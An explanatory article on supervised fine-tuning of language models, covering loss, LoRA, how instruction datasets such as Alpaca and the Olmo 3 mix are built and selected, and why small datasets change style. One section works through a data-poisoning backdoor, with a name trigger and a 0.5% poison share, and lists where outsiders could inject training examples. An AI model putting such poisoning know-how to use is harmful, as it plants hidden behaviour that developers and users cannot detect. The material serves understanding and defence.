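# Small supervised fine-tuning datasets: how they change a language model's style and carry targeted behaviours

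## What supervised fine-tuning is and how small its datasets are

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model by training it to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Developers apply it to a model that has already learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, mainly to turn that model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. SFT datasets are small by the standards of the field, but a few thousand to tens of thousands of examples can change a model's style. Style here means the model's tone, the length and layout of its answers, the language it writes in and how it refuses requests, as distinct from the facts it states. Someone who alters a few hundred of the examples can also give the model a behaviour that its developer never asked for and may never notice.

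### The order of training

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code through the model and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about the world, but it only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as in an exam paper, because both are plausible continuations.

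The later stages are easiest to follow in a project that published all of them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the full training of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter rounds of the same kind of training then completed the base model, one on 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents.

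SFT came next and trained the model on written-out responses. Preference training followed. Each of its examples holds two responses to the same prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, which came last, the model writes its own responses, a checking program or a second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Of these three methods, only SFT trains the model to copy a supplied text token by token, so only an SFT example can specify a response exactly.

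This order is customary but not required. The same team also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The distinction between a base model and an assistant is also less clear than the definitions suggest, because Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data in the 100-billion-token round, before SFT. When a few thousand examples appear to teach a recent base model to converse, the model may have learned some of that earlier.

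### One example and its loss

An SFT dataset consists of instruction-response pairs, each containing a prompt and the response the model should give, such as "What is the capital of France?" and "Paris." Before training, software wraps each pair in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that mark whose turn it is. The model then receives the pair as a single sequence of tokens: a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a closing marker. When the model is in use, a chat application puts the same markers around the user's message and opens the assistant's turn. The model still replies by continuing the text, until it produces the closing marker.

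Training needs a number that measures how far the model is from giving the desired response. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, the SFT loss is

loss = −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁) ]

where p is the probability the model assigns to a token, given the prompt and the response tokens before it. A token that the model already considers certain adds nothing to the loss. One that it considers nearly impossible adds a great deal. This is the next-token loss of pretraining, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out; the data have changed, and so has the choice of which tokens count.

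With invented but reasonable probabilities and natural logarithms, the three response tokens of the example work out as follows.

| Response token | Probability before SFT | Loss before | Probability after SFT | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Full stop | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Closing marker | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Whole response | 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.684 | 0.38 |

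The probability of the whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its loss is the sum of their losses. Two thirds of the initial loss comes from the closing marker, and less than a quarter comes from "Paris", the only token that carries a fact. Training also pushes hardest on the marker, because the push on a token's score is proportional to one minus the token's probability, which is 0.99 for the marker and 0.80 for "Paris". Even the 0.80 partly reflects the form of the answer, since much of the missing probability may lie on openings such as "The", which lead to the same fact in a longer sentence.

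The formula leaves out the prompt tokens, so the model reads them but is not trained to predict them. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to answer questions rather than write them, and that counting prompt tokens wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed counting the instruction as well, leaving out only the template's markers. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) then varied the weights on prompt and response tokens across five models and three datasets. A low-to-moderate weight on prompt tokens and a moderate-to-high weight on response tokens gave the best models, and the standard loss, which ignores prompt tokens, often did worse.

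### Updates, and the low-rank shortcut

Training software averages the loss over a batch of pairs, say 128, before adjusting the weights. It computes the gradient of this average, which gives how fast the loss would rise or fall as each weight increased, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, and most SFT runs make several. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained on 1,000 pairs for 15 epochs in batches of 32, or about 470 updates, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001.

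Full fine-tuning moves every weight in the model, and for a large model that takes a great deal of memory. Many of the experiments on small datasets therefore use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Most of a model's weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W fixed and adds a trainable correction to it:

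W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, so BA has the same shape as W. The rank r is small by choice.

OpenAI's GPT-3 has an internal width of 12,288, so a square matrix of that width holds about 151 million weights. At rank 4, B and A hold 49,152 numbers each, or 98,304 together, which is one trained number for every 1,536 in the original matrix. B starts as all zeros, so the correction BA is zero at first and training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the developer can add BA to W, and the finished model runs no slower than before. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer at rank 4, which cut the size of a saved GPT-3 fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

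Hu and colleagues conjectured that a low-rank correction is enough because the change a model needs for a new task is itself low-rank, however many weights the model has. Later evidence broadly supports this, at least for small datasets. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. On small and medium-sized instruction datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning, with a learning rate about ten times higher. LoRA fell behind when the dataset exceeded what the correction could store. It also did worse when applied only to the attention matrices, as in the original paper, even with the same number of trained weights.

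LoRA and full fine-tuning can reach the same loss but change the model in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) examined the weight matrices each method produces and found very different structure in them. A result about planted behaviour under one method may therefore not hold under the other.

### The scale of the data

A fine-tuning dataset of 50,000 prompt-response pairs, averaging 300 tokens each, contains 15 million tokens. A pretraining corpus of 6 trillion tokens is 400,000 times as large.

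Fine-tuning also makes far fewer updates than pretraining. Three epochs over 50,000 pairs at a batch size of 128 take about 1,170 updates. The smaller Olmo 3 base model was trained on 5.93 trillion tokens in batches of about 4.2 million, or about 1.4 million updates, roughly 1,200 times as many. Each pretraining update also averaged over about a hundred times more text than a batch of 128 short pairs. For the instruct version of that model, Ettinger and colleagues set the SFT learning rate at about a quarter of the pretraining peak, so they did not use larger steps to make up for the smaller number of updates.

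A dataset's size can also be measured, in a third way, by how much information it contains. Thinking Machines estimates that language datasets typically have a loss of about 1 bit per token, so memorising 15 million tokens takes at most about 15 million bits. That is less than 2 megabytes, about the size of a photograph. Earlier research that the company cites found that a network can store about 2 bits per trained weight, so 7.5 million LoRA weights could hold the whole set. On an 8-billion-weight model, a rank-1 LoRA has about 3 million weights, so rank 3 would be enough. This estimate is rough, because the 2-bit figure comes from synthetic data and very long training, and a model that learns general habits from its examples needs less capacity than one that memorises them. But it does show that capacity is not the limiting factor for a dataset of this size.

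Some SFT datasets are larger. The Olmo 3 mixes contain more than two million prompts and between 3.4 and 45 billion tokens, though even the largest is less than 1% the size of the pretraining text.

### Poisoned examples, triggers and backdoors

Suppose an attacker can insert pairs into the 50,000 but has no access to the weights. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this the most common assumption in research on such attacks. The attacker replaces 250 pairs. In each replacement, the prompt is an ordinary English question that mentions a certain person's name, and the response is a correct, polite answer in German.

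Those 250 pairs are poisoned examples, meaning that someone has written or altered them to give the model a behaviour its trainer does not want. The other 49,750 are clean examples, so the poison count is 250 and the poison share is 0.5%. If the attack works, the model answers English questions in German when the name appears and in English otherwise. The name is the trigger, the feature of a prompt that switches on the planted behaviour. The planted behaviour is a backdoor if it appears when the trigger is present and not otherwise.

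A developer would quickly notice a model that answered everybody in German, but could miss a backdoor that made it do so only after a trigger, because ordinary test prompts do not contain the trigger. A trigger can be more complex than a single word. Li and colleagues list long text templates, themes and cues that work across languages among the forms in the literature, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. They distinguish backdoors from a general loss of safe behaviour after fine-tuning, which needs no trigger, but note that one attack can cause both.

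Researchers score a backdoor by its attack success rate, the percentage of prompts containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. If the tester writes 200 new English questions that include the trigger name and the model answers 184 of them in German, the rate is 92%. A model that always wrote German would score 100%, so the tester also needs 200 questions without the name, which the model should almost never answer in German. Anyone can check whether an answer is in German, but the score for a planted behaviour such as subtly bad advice depends on who or what judges the answers.

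At 300 tokens each, the poisoned pairs total 75,000 tokens, or one for every 80 million tokens of pretraining text. A batch of 128 pairs contains 0.64 poisoned pairs on average, and slightly more than half of the batches contain none.

These proportions raise the questions of why about 1,170 small updates change so much in a model shaped by 1.4 million larger ones, and what they leave unchanged. The German example suggests that the answers are connected. Its 250 examples contain 75,000 tokens, about as much text as a short novel, which is too little to learn German from. A model that switches to fluent German after training on them must have already known the language and learned from the examples when to use it.

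## How instruction-response datasets are built

To build an SFT dataset, a developer collects prompts that resemble what users will ask, obtains a response to each, and removes faulty pairs, duplicates, and any that overlap with its planned tests. It then decides how much of each kind of pair to include. The responses take the most work, because a good answer takes far longer to write than a question. Most methods tried since 2021 differ in who or what writes the responses.

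### Who writes the pairs

The earliest large collections needed almost no new writing because they reused published datasets that already included correct answers. Each dataset covered a single task, such as judging whether a review is favourable or whether one sentence follows from another. In 2021 a team at Google converted 62 such datasets into instructions under the name FLAN, writing about ten templates for each. A template might turn a film review labelled "positive" into a prompt asking whether the reviewer liked the film, with the label as the response. Later versions covered more than 1,800 tasks. Converted pairs take little work to produce and are usually correct, but many of the responses are a word or a short phrase, so a model trained only on such pairs learns to answer curtly. The tasks also differ from what people ask an assistant to do, because researchers had chosen them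 for being easy to score.

For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI paid about 40 contractors to write responses to roughly 13,000 prompts. The contractors also wrote most of the prompts, and customers of OpenAI's programming interface supplied the rest. OpenAI did not release the dataset. A developer that pays writers can control style closely by telling them how long an answer should be and when to refuse. But this method is slow and expensive, and the model learns the habits of a few dozen people, most of them English speakers.

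More than 5,000 volunteers on the staff of Databricks, a software company, wrote about 15,000 instruction-response pairs in March and April 2023. The company published them as Dolly under a licence that allowed commercial use. The guidelines let the volunteers copy passages from Wikipedia for some kinds of question, so the dataset contains errors from Wikipedia. The pairs also vary a good deal in how carefully they were written and spelled.

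Self-Instruct, published in December 2022 by a group led from the University of Washington, had already introduced a much cheaper method, in which a language model writes the pairs. People wrote 175 example tasks, called seeds, to start a pool. The software showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the pool, prompted it for new ones, and discarded any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one. The rest joined the pool, and GPT-3 wrote the responses as well. Repeating this loop produced about 52,000 instructions. When the researchers checked 200 of the results by hand, only 54% were sound in every part.

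Stanford's Alpaca project (2023) started from the same 175 seed tasks as Self-Instruct and used a stronger OpenAI model to generate 52,002 pairs for less than $500. The Self-Instruct group had trained GPT-3 on its own output, whereas the Stanford team trained a much smaller model, Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on the output of a better one, which researchers call the teacher.

Dataset builders now usually obtain responses from a teacher model, and the size of the dataset depends mainly on the cost of running that model. The fine-tuning mix for the smaller reasoning version of Olmo 3 has 2.27 million examples, with responses mostly from two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The trained model picks up the teacher's mistakes and mannerisms, generally more readily than its abilities. A model trained on ChatGPT's answers may even identify itself as ChatGPT.

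A teacher model can answer any number of prompts, but prompts generated from seed examples tend to resemble those examples. Logs of real conversations are more varied. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) collected a million of them for its WildChat dataset by offering free access to ChatGPT and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. Each log contains a real prompt and a teacher's response. Many of these prompts are useless for training, such as bare greetings, unsafe requests, and requests for images from a text-only model. Ettinger and colleagues capped WildChat at 35% of the prompts in their preference data.

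### Filters, duplicates and test questions

Teacher models produce responses in bulk, so developers check them with software. Ettinger and colleagues wrote a series of filters for their reasoning data and reused them for the chat data. The filters discarded pairs with unclear or non-commercial licences, incomplete responses, and text that mentioned other developers' models or gave a model's knowledge cutoff date. They also removed responses in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese and responses that repeated a sentence ten times or more (about 0.1% of QwQ-32B's output). Each filter removed 1% or less of most collections. A separate classifier sorted prompts by topic so that the team could remove requests for pictures and reduce the number of greetings.

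Most of these filters catch faults of form. How to check whether a response is correct depends on the task. A program can count words if the prompt asked for fewer than 100, and it can run code against test cases, but the tests may be wrong if a model wrote them. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code*, learnycurve's first-person account of preparing Python problems for the project, says that if a solution passed fewer than 80% of its tests, the whole problem was discarded, on the assumption that the question or the solution was bad. If it passed more, only the failing tests were removed. About 187,000 problems remained. No comparable check exists for ordinary conversation, so the developer has to rely on the teacher or on another model's assessment.

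Duplicates matter because a pair that appears ten times in the dataset contributes to the gradient ten times in every epoch. Software finds exact copies by comparing text. It finds near copies by counting shared words or by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning and are similar for questions with the same meaning but different wording. Some repetition is deliberate. The Olmo 3 reasoning mix contains up to 16 different worked solutions to the same mathematics problem, so the 752,997 examples in its largest component cover only around 50,000 problems.

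Dataset builders also need to keep benchmark questions out of the training data, because otherwise the model's score on that benchmark no longer measures ability. Ettinger and colleagues split each test question into overlapping sequences of eight tokens and removed any training example that contained at least half of a question's sequences. A question of 27 tokens has 20 such sequences, so ten matches were enough to remove an example. The team made exceptions for stock phrases and for mathematical notation, where short symbols match by accident. This method would miss a paraphrased or translated test question, because it shares few exact sequences with the original.

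### The Olmo 3 mix

The Dolci Instruct SFT mix, the fine-tuning data for the chat version of Olmo 3, combines nearly all of these methods. Its 2,152,112 examples come from 22 collections, grouped by kind in this table.

| Kind of data | Examples | Share | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 21.9% | Logic Puzzles, Verifiable Reasoning |
| Code | 328,614 | 15.3% | Python Algorithms, Evol CodeAlpaca, Tülu 3 Persona Python |
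| Conversation | 309,538 | 14.4% | WildChat, OpenAssistant |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% | three Tülu 3 Persona sets, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Use of search engines and other software | 227,579 | 10.6% | Tool Use |
| Instructions with exact constraints | 136,833 | 6.4% | Precise IF |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% | CoCoNot, WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak |
| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% | OpenThoughts3 science, SciRiff |
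| Many languages | 99,987 | 4.6% | Aya |
| Converted tasks and tables | 94,981 | 4.4% | FLAN, TableGPT |
| "Hardcoded" examples | 69 | 0.003% | Hardcoded |

The mixture still includes datasets built with the early methods. FLAN contributes 89,981 examples, and OpenAssistant, a 2023 project in which volunteers wrote both sides of the conversation, contributes 7,132. Fourteen of the 22 components have fewer than 100,000 examples, a size that would have made a complete SFT dataset in 2023. Several counts fall just short of a round number (19,999, 49,980, 99,987), which suggests that the developers sampled a fixed number of examples from a larger source and then filtered out a few.

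A component of a training dataset may differ from the original dataset it is named after. Ettinger and colleagues kept prompts that had been answered by older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but replaced the responses with new ones from GPT-4.1. Two models trained on "WildChat" may therefore have learned from responses written by different models. Ettinger and colleagues also took science examples from a reasoning dataset, deleted the step-by-step working and kept the final answers. Much of the tool-use data contains no human writing. For about 200,000 examples, OpenAI models generated the user's request, the assistant's actions and the simulated software's replies.

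The 69 hardcoded examples are by far the smallest component. Ai2's *Tulu 3 Datasets*, the published training data for the institute's previous family of assistants, includes 24 examples with the same label. Most of them tell the model who it is. When asked its name, it should answer Tülu and explain that a tülu is a cross between two kinds of camel. When asked whether it is ChatGPT, it should say no and name Ai2 as its maker. The others deal with awkward inputs, such as a greeting, a blank message or random keystrokes. The Olmo 3 examples almost certainly serve the same purpose. Removing other companies' names from the data helps, but a model trained on so many of OpenAI's responses would still be unlikely to call itself Olmo without examples that give its name.

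Hand-written facts also go out of date. One of the 24 examples describes a model "expected in early 2024", although Tülu 3 came out in November 2024. The published file repeats the 24 examples, which gives each one more weight in training.

About one example in 31,000 in the Olmo 3 mix is hardcoded. The developers expect these few examples to determine the model's answers to a narrow class of questions without affecting its other answers, an effect that attackers also exploit when they poison training data.

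### Deciding the proportions

To choose the mix, Ettinger and colleagues trained one model on a base set of 100,000 examples and others on the same set plus up to 100,000 examples from a single category. They used the older OLMo 2 for these experiments. The model trained on the base set alone averaged 29.0 over eight benchmarks, and adding WildChat raised the average to 30.9. Most of the gain came from AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges the quality of chat responses. The AlpacaEval score rose from 5.8 to 19.2, while the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, rose only from 50.0 to 51.9.

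Other additions involved trade-offs. Examples with exact constraints raised the score for following such constraints from 61.7 to 74.1, but lowered a coding score from 23.2 to 14.6. Mathematics data raised one mathematics score from 6.6 to 14.2, but lowered the constraint score to 54.0. Safety data lowered the average to 27.0, but none of the eight benchmarks measures safety, so this was no reason to leave that data out of the final mix. Small experiments like these show only what each category does alone, not how 22 components interact at full size.

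The team trained the chat model in two rounds of SFT, first on the reasoning data, which teaches long working before each answer, and then on the chat mix. In a comparison on an intermediate version, starting the chat round from the reasoning-trained model instead of the base model raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. The resulting model gave short answers without the long working, so the second round replaced the style of the first but kept some of its benefit.

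Other groups can now adopt the whole mix, as Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did in *Alignment Pretraining*. They used it to fine-tune four models they had pretrained from scratch to study how writing about AI affects a model's behaviour. The mix's safety examples mostly concern users who ask for something harmful or toxic, not AI systems that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues suspect that this gap is why their best-behaved model chose harmful actions slightly more often after the later training than before it.

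### Selecting pairs by quality, diversity and difficulty

Mixing sets the amount of each collection. Selection picks individual pairs, usually by some combination of quality, diversity and difficulty.

Quality means how good the response is. Zhou and colleagues chose the 1,000 pairs of LIMA largely by hand, which does not scale. Others have a strong model grade each pair, or train a small model to imitate its grades. These graders have biases. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that DEITA, a popular grader they used, favoured short examples, so they set quotas for each range of lengths.

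Selecting for diversity keeps the subset from filling with variations on one good question. A simple method ranks all pairs by some score, works down the list, and skips any pair whose embedding is too close to one already chosen. Cui and colleagues instead trained a network to break each conversation into learned concepts. Each concept a pair covers adds to its score, but adds less the more often the subset already covers that concept.

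Difficulty has a widely used formula, the instruction-following difficulty score. It compares the model's loss on the response when the model sees the prompt with its loss on the same response when it does not:

difficulty = perplexity of the response with the prompt ÷ perplexity of the response without it

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Suppose a response has an average loss of 1.2 with the prompt and 1.6 without it. The perplexities are 3.32 and 4.95, and the score is their ratio, 0.67. Dividing the losses instead would give 0.75, so scores based on losses are not comparable with scores based on perplexities. A low score means the prompt already gives the model most of what it needs to produce the response, so training on the pair would teach it little. A high score means the model does not yet make much use of the prompt. At 1 or above, the prompt does not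 help at all, usually because the response does not fit the question, and developers discard the pair.

The best-ranked pairs therefore have scores close to those of the pairs that developers discard. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) shows why this is a problem. If the prompt raises the log-probability of every token in a response by just 0.01, the score is 0.99, close to the maximum, even though no token depends much on the prompt. In a version of Alpaca with responses from GPT-4, the prompt made almost no difference to between 22% and 28% of response tokens, depending on the model that computed the score. The score is also sensitive to small changes in wording. In one arithmetic question, replacing "average" with "mean" made it drop sharply.

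Fu and colleagues changed the score to count only the tokens that the prompt affects most. They also added random noise to each pair's embeddings and preferred pairs whose scores stayed high and steady. Models trained on the 5% of a dataset ranked highest by this method beat models trained on all of it by up to 5.48 points, averaged over eight benchmarks.

### Does a tenth of the data do as well as the whole?

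Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, measured a model's loss on each response with the prompt alone, then again after also showing it the most similar other pair in the dataset. They kept the pairs for which the extra example helped least, on the theory that these mark the model's weaknesses. The table gives their results for Alpaca and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. In the third column, a score above 1 means that a judge model rated the answers of the model trained on the subset better than those of the model trained on the full dataset.

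| Share of Alpaca | Pairs | Preference score | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 52,002 | 1.000 | 55.25 |
| 1% | 520 | 1.127 | 56.17 |
| 5% | 2,600 | 1.214 | 56.91 |
| 10% | 5,200 | 1.228 | 57.36 |
| 15% | 7,800 | 1.248 | 57.08 |

Han and Huang (2026), in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, ranked pairs by almost the opposite principle. They placed each pair before related prompts as a worked example and measured how much it lowered the prompts' difficulty scores. With Llama 3.1 8B, the top-ranked 10% of the GPT-4 version of Alpaca had a preference score of 1.215, where 1 means equal wins and losses, so its wins exceeded its losses by 21.5% of the prompts. The subset also won on most benchmarks. On WizardLM, a dataset of harder, multi-step instructions, the full set scored nearly 3 points higher in school mathematics for both models they tested.

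These results show that a small subset can match or beat the whole of these particular datasets. They are weaker evidence that any one method finds the right pairs. Han and Huang compared their ranking with the standard difficulty ranking, and on Alpaca the top tenths of the two lists had 10.1% of their pairs in common. Two random lists would share 10%. Yet the pairs that a standard difficulty method selected gave a preference score of 1.198, almost the same as 1.215. If nearly unrelated choices of pairs work about equally well, much of the benefit probably comes from something that the subsets have in common, such as fewer bad responses. (The abstract describes difficulty and usefulness as negatively correlated. The rank correlations in the paper are positive but modest, at 0.39 and 0.26.)

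Response length could also explain the gains. Cui and colleagues point out that choosing the longest responses works well, and Ettinger and colleagues found that judge models tend to prefer longer answers. A method that happens to pick long responses would therefore raise preference scores without necessarily improving the answers. Benchmarks with fixed answers are less susceptible to this bias, and the gains on them are smaller. In the table above, training on 520 pairs beat training on the full set by less than a point.

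How much selection helps also depends on the pool. Alpaca is small and has many flawed responses, so almost any sensible filter improves it. On large pools, as Cui and colleagues note, elaborate methods do not always beat random selection. This is to be expected where developers have already removed the worst examples, because a random 50,000 from a large, clean pool covers the same topics in about the same proportions. Selection methods should therefore be compared with random selection, which is harder to beat than training on the full dataset. Cui and colleagues chose 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tülu 3, about 5%, and at three model sizes their subset outperformed both a random 50,000 and the full pool. Careful selection can therefore still help at that scale, but there is stronger evidence that most of a large SFT dataset is redundant.

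### Where outsiders can write examples

Few of the 2.15 million examples in the Olmo 3 mix came from its developers. User logs are the source most open to outsiders, since anyone who talks to a chatbot that records conversations can write a prompt that may later enter a dataset. When the developer obtains new responses, as the Olmo 3 team did for WildChat, the outsider controls only the prompt. The prompt can still ask for an unusual answer, but the training example then includes that request, so the model learns to follow a request.

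Contractors and volunteers control both the instruction and the response in the pairs they write. One careless or hostile writer could have added a few bad examples to Dolly, which had 5,000 writers, or several hundred to InstructGPT's dataset, whose 40 contractors wrote more than 300 each on average.

Through public repositories, an outsider can contribute a whole dataset at once. Developers build mixes from these uploaded datasets, whose files often change while their names stay the same. The contents of a popular dataset spread to every mix that includes it, and then to groups that adopt a finished mix, such as Tice and colleagues.

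Teacher models write most of the responses, so whoever trained a teacher influences every response it writes. A teacher can also pass on traits that are not visible in the text. Less obviously, the owner of a web page can affect a dataset without submitting anything to it. For example, part of the Olmo 3 tool-use data records a GPT-5 agent searching the live web, and the training examples include summaries of the pages it opened.

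The filters described above would not remove the 250 German answers from the earlier example, because those answers are complete, correct and free of repetition, and contain no Chinese characters. If the 50,000-pair dataset containing them became part of a mix the size of Olmo 3's, there would still be 250 poisoned examples, but their share would fall from 0.5% to about 0.01%, or one example in 8,600.

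## Why a small dataset can change how a model writes

A base model's pretraining text includes encyclopedias, forum arguments, advice columns, recipes and film scripts. The model has to reproduce the tone and layout of each to predict them well, so it can already write in most styles an SFT dataset might contain. Fine-tuning only has to make one of them the default, which takes far less data than teaching a style from scratch.

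Zhou and colleagues published the best-known version of this idea in May 2023 and called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. "Alignment" here means turning a base model into a useful assistant. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that what it learns from alignment is which of the many formats it already knows to use in its replies to people. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model, and the researchers built the LIMA dataset to test that.

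### LIMA

The 1,000 pairs contain about 750,000 tokens. Of these pairs, 400 came from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from a collection of converted language tasks. The researchers wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied prompts but uniform responses, so they used software to remove Stack Exchange answers that used the first person or fell outside a set range of lengths, and they wrote many of their own answers to acknowledge the question before answering it.

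The team fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on these pairs. As training went on, perplexity on held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but the model's responses got better. The researchers therefore judged responses to 50 prompts they had set aside, and chose a version saved between the fifth and tenth epochs, after roughly 160 to 310 updates.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new prompts with those of other models from April 2023.

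| Compared with | LIMA's response equal or better |
|---|---|
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

These figures count ties in LIMA's favour, so the workers preferred GPT-4's response in 57% of cases. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on the 52,000 pairs of Alpaca. The researchers graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and judged that 44 met the prompt's requirements and 25 were excellent. The results were similar on 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, where 16 responses met the requirements and nine were excellent.

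Zhou and colleagues tested which properties of the data mattered by training 7-billion-parameter models on other datasets, mostly of 2,000 pairs, and having ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Training on filtered Stack Exchange data also earned higher grades than training on wikiHow data, which has good responses but only "how to" prompts. This suggests that diverse prompts help, though the two sources also differ in other ways. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples, even sixteenfold, made no visible difference to the grade.

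The hypothesis predicts that plateau if the examples mainly identify a style, because further examples of the same style add little. Other measures may not plateau. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that style and format errors levelled off after about 100 examples. Their main objection to the hypothesis, however, is that skill in tasks such as mathematics kept growing with more examples, following a power law.

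LIMA also found large effects from much smaller groups of examples. Its 1,000 training pairs are all single exchanges, and the model trained on them failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. A new version, trained from the base model with 30 dialogues added to the data, failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. In another trial, adding six examples with strict layouts greatly improved responses to prompts that specified a structure. The model could then write a marketing plan with the required sections, although the training data contained no marketing plans.

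The training was less successful at teaching refusals. The dataset included 13 examples in which the assistant declined all or part of a harmful request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. The researchers did not train a version without the 13 examples, so their effect is unknown, though a later test suggests it was small. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measured how harmful a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's responses to dangerous requests were, with higher scores meaning more harm and Meta's own chat version scoring 1.00. The base model scored 3.84, which rose to 4.63 after training on LIMA's dataset. A likely reason for the increase is that the other 987 examples all teach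 the model to do as the user asks.

### A mixture of styles

Suppose a user asks a base model how to get a wine stain out of a carpet. The text might continue as a helpful answer, a joke from another forum member, a list of similar questions or the next line of a short story. If each possible style is s, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is a weighted average over styles:

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) p(y | x, s)

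The weight p(s | x) is the probability that text following prompt x is in style s. The other factor, p(y | x, s), is the probability of response y given that prompt and style. In this account, fine-tuning mostly changes the first factor, while the knowledge of how to remove a stain is part of the second.

If each training pair counts as evidence about which style is wanted, Bayes' rule gives the change in the weights on the styles. Each pair multiplies the odds on a style by the probability of the response under that style divided by its probability under the alternatives. The natural logarithm of this ratio, measured in nats, is the strength of the evidence. One nat means the response is e (about 2.72) times as probable under the style as under the alternatives.

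If a style starts with a weight of 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and each example adds 1 nat of evidence for it, then ten examples multiply the odds by e¹⁰ (about 22,026), raising them to about 222 to 1.

| Examples | Odds on the style | Weight of the style |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1 to 4.9 | 16.9% |
| 5 | 1.5 to 1 | 60.0% |
| 7 | 11 to 1 | 91.7% |
| 10 | 222 to 1 | 99.6% |

One nat of evidence per example is a modest assumption. A 300-token response provides that much if each token is on average a third of one percent more probable under the style than under the alternatives. Each example multiplies the odds in favour of the style, so even a very rare style does not need many more examples. If the starting odds were a hundred times worse, the model would need fewer than five extra examples.

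The idea comes from research on prompting. Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, because it infers a hidden concept that the examples share. They proved that this works when the pretraining text comes from a mixture of simple statistical processes. According to *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), researchers can now observe trained models maintaining and updating probabilities for such concepts.

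*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) applies similar reasoning to fine-tuning, with characters in place of styles. In this model, pretraining gives a language model a distribution over characters the assistant might be. Each training pair then raises the weight of characters who would give that response to that prompt and lowers the weight of those who would not.

### Where the mixture account fails

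SFT does not apply Bayes' rule. How much it changes a model depends on the learning rate and the number of epochs, and ten examples seen once at LIMA's learning rate would barely affect the model. Repeating an example in SFT also adds to the change, whereas under Bayes' rule a second copy is no new evidence.

The gradient does at least point the same way. Suppose the model computes the style weights from a set of scores, one for each style, using the standard softmax function. The push that a training pair gives to the score of style s is then

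p(s | x, y) − p(s | x)

or the weight of the style after seeing the response minus its weight before. For a style with a weight of 1% and a response that is unmistakably in that style, the push is 0.99. If all 128 pairs in a batch share the style, they all push the same score upwards and the average push is still 0.99. A fact that appears in only one of those pairs contributes just 1/128 of the average. A consistent style therefore has a large advantage over any single fact in the same dataset.

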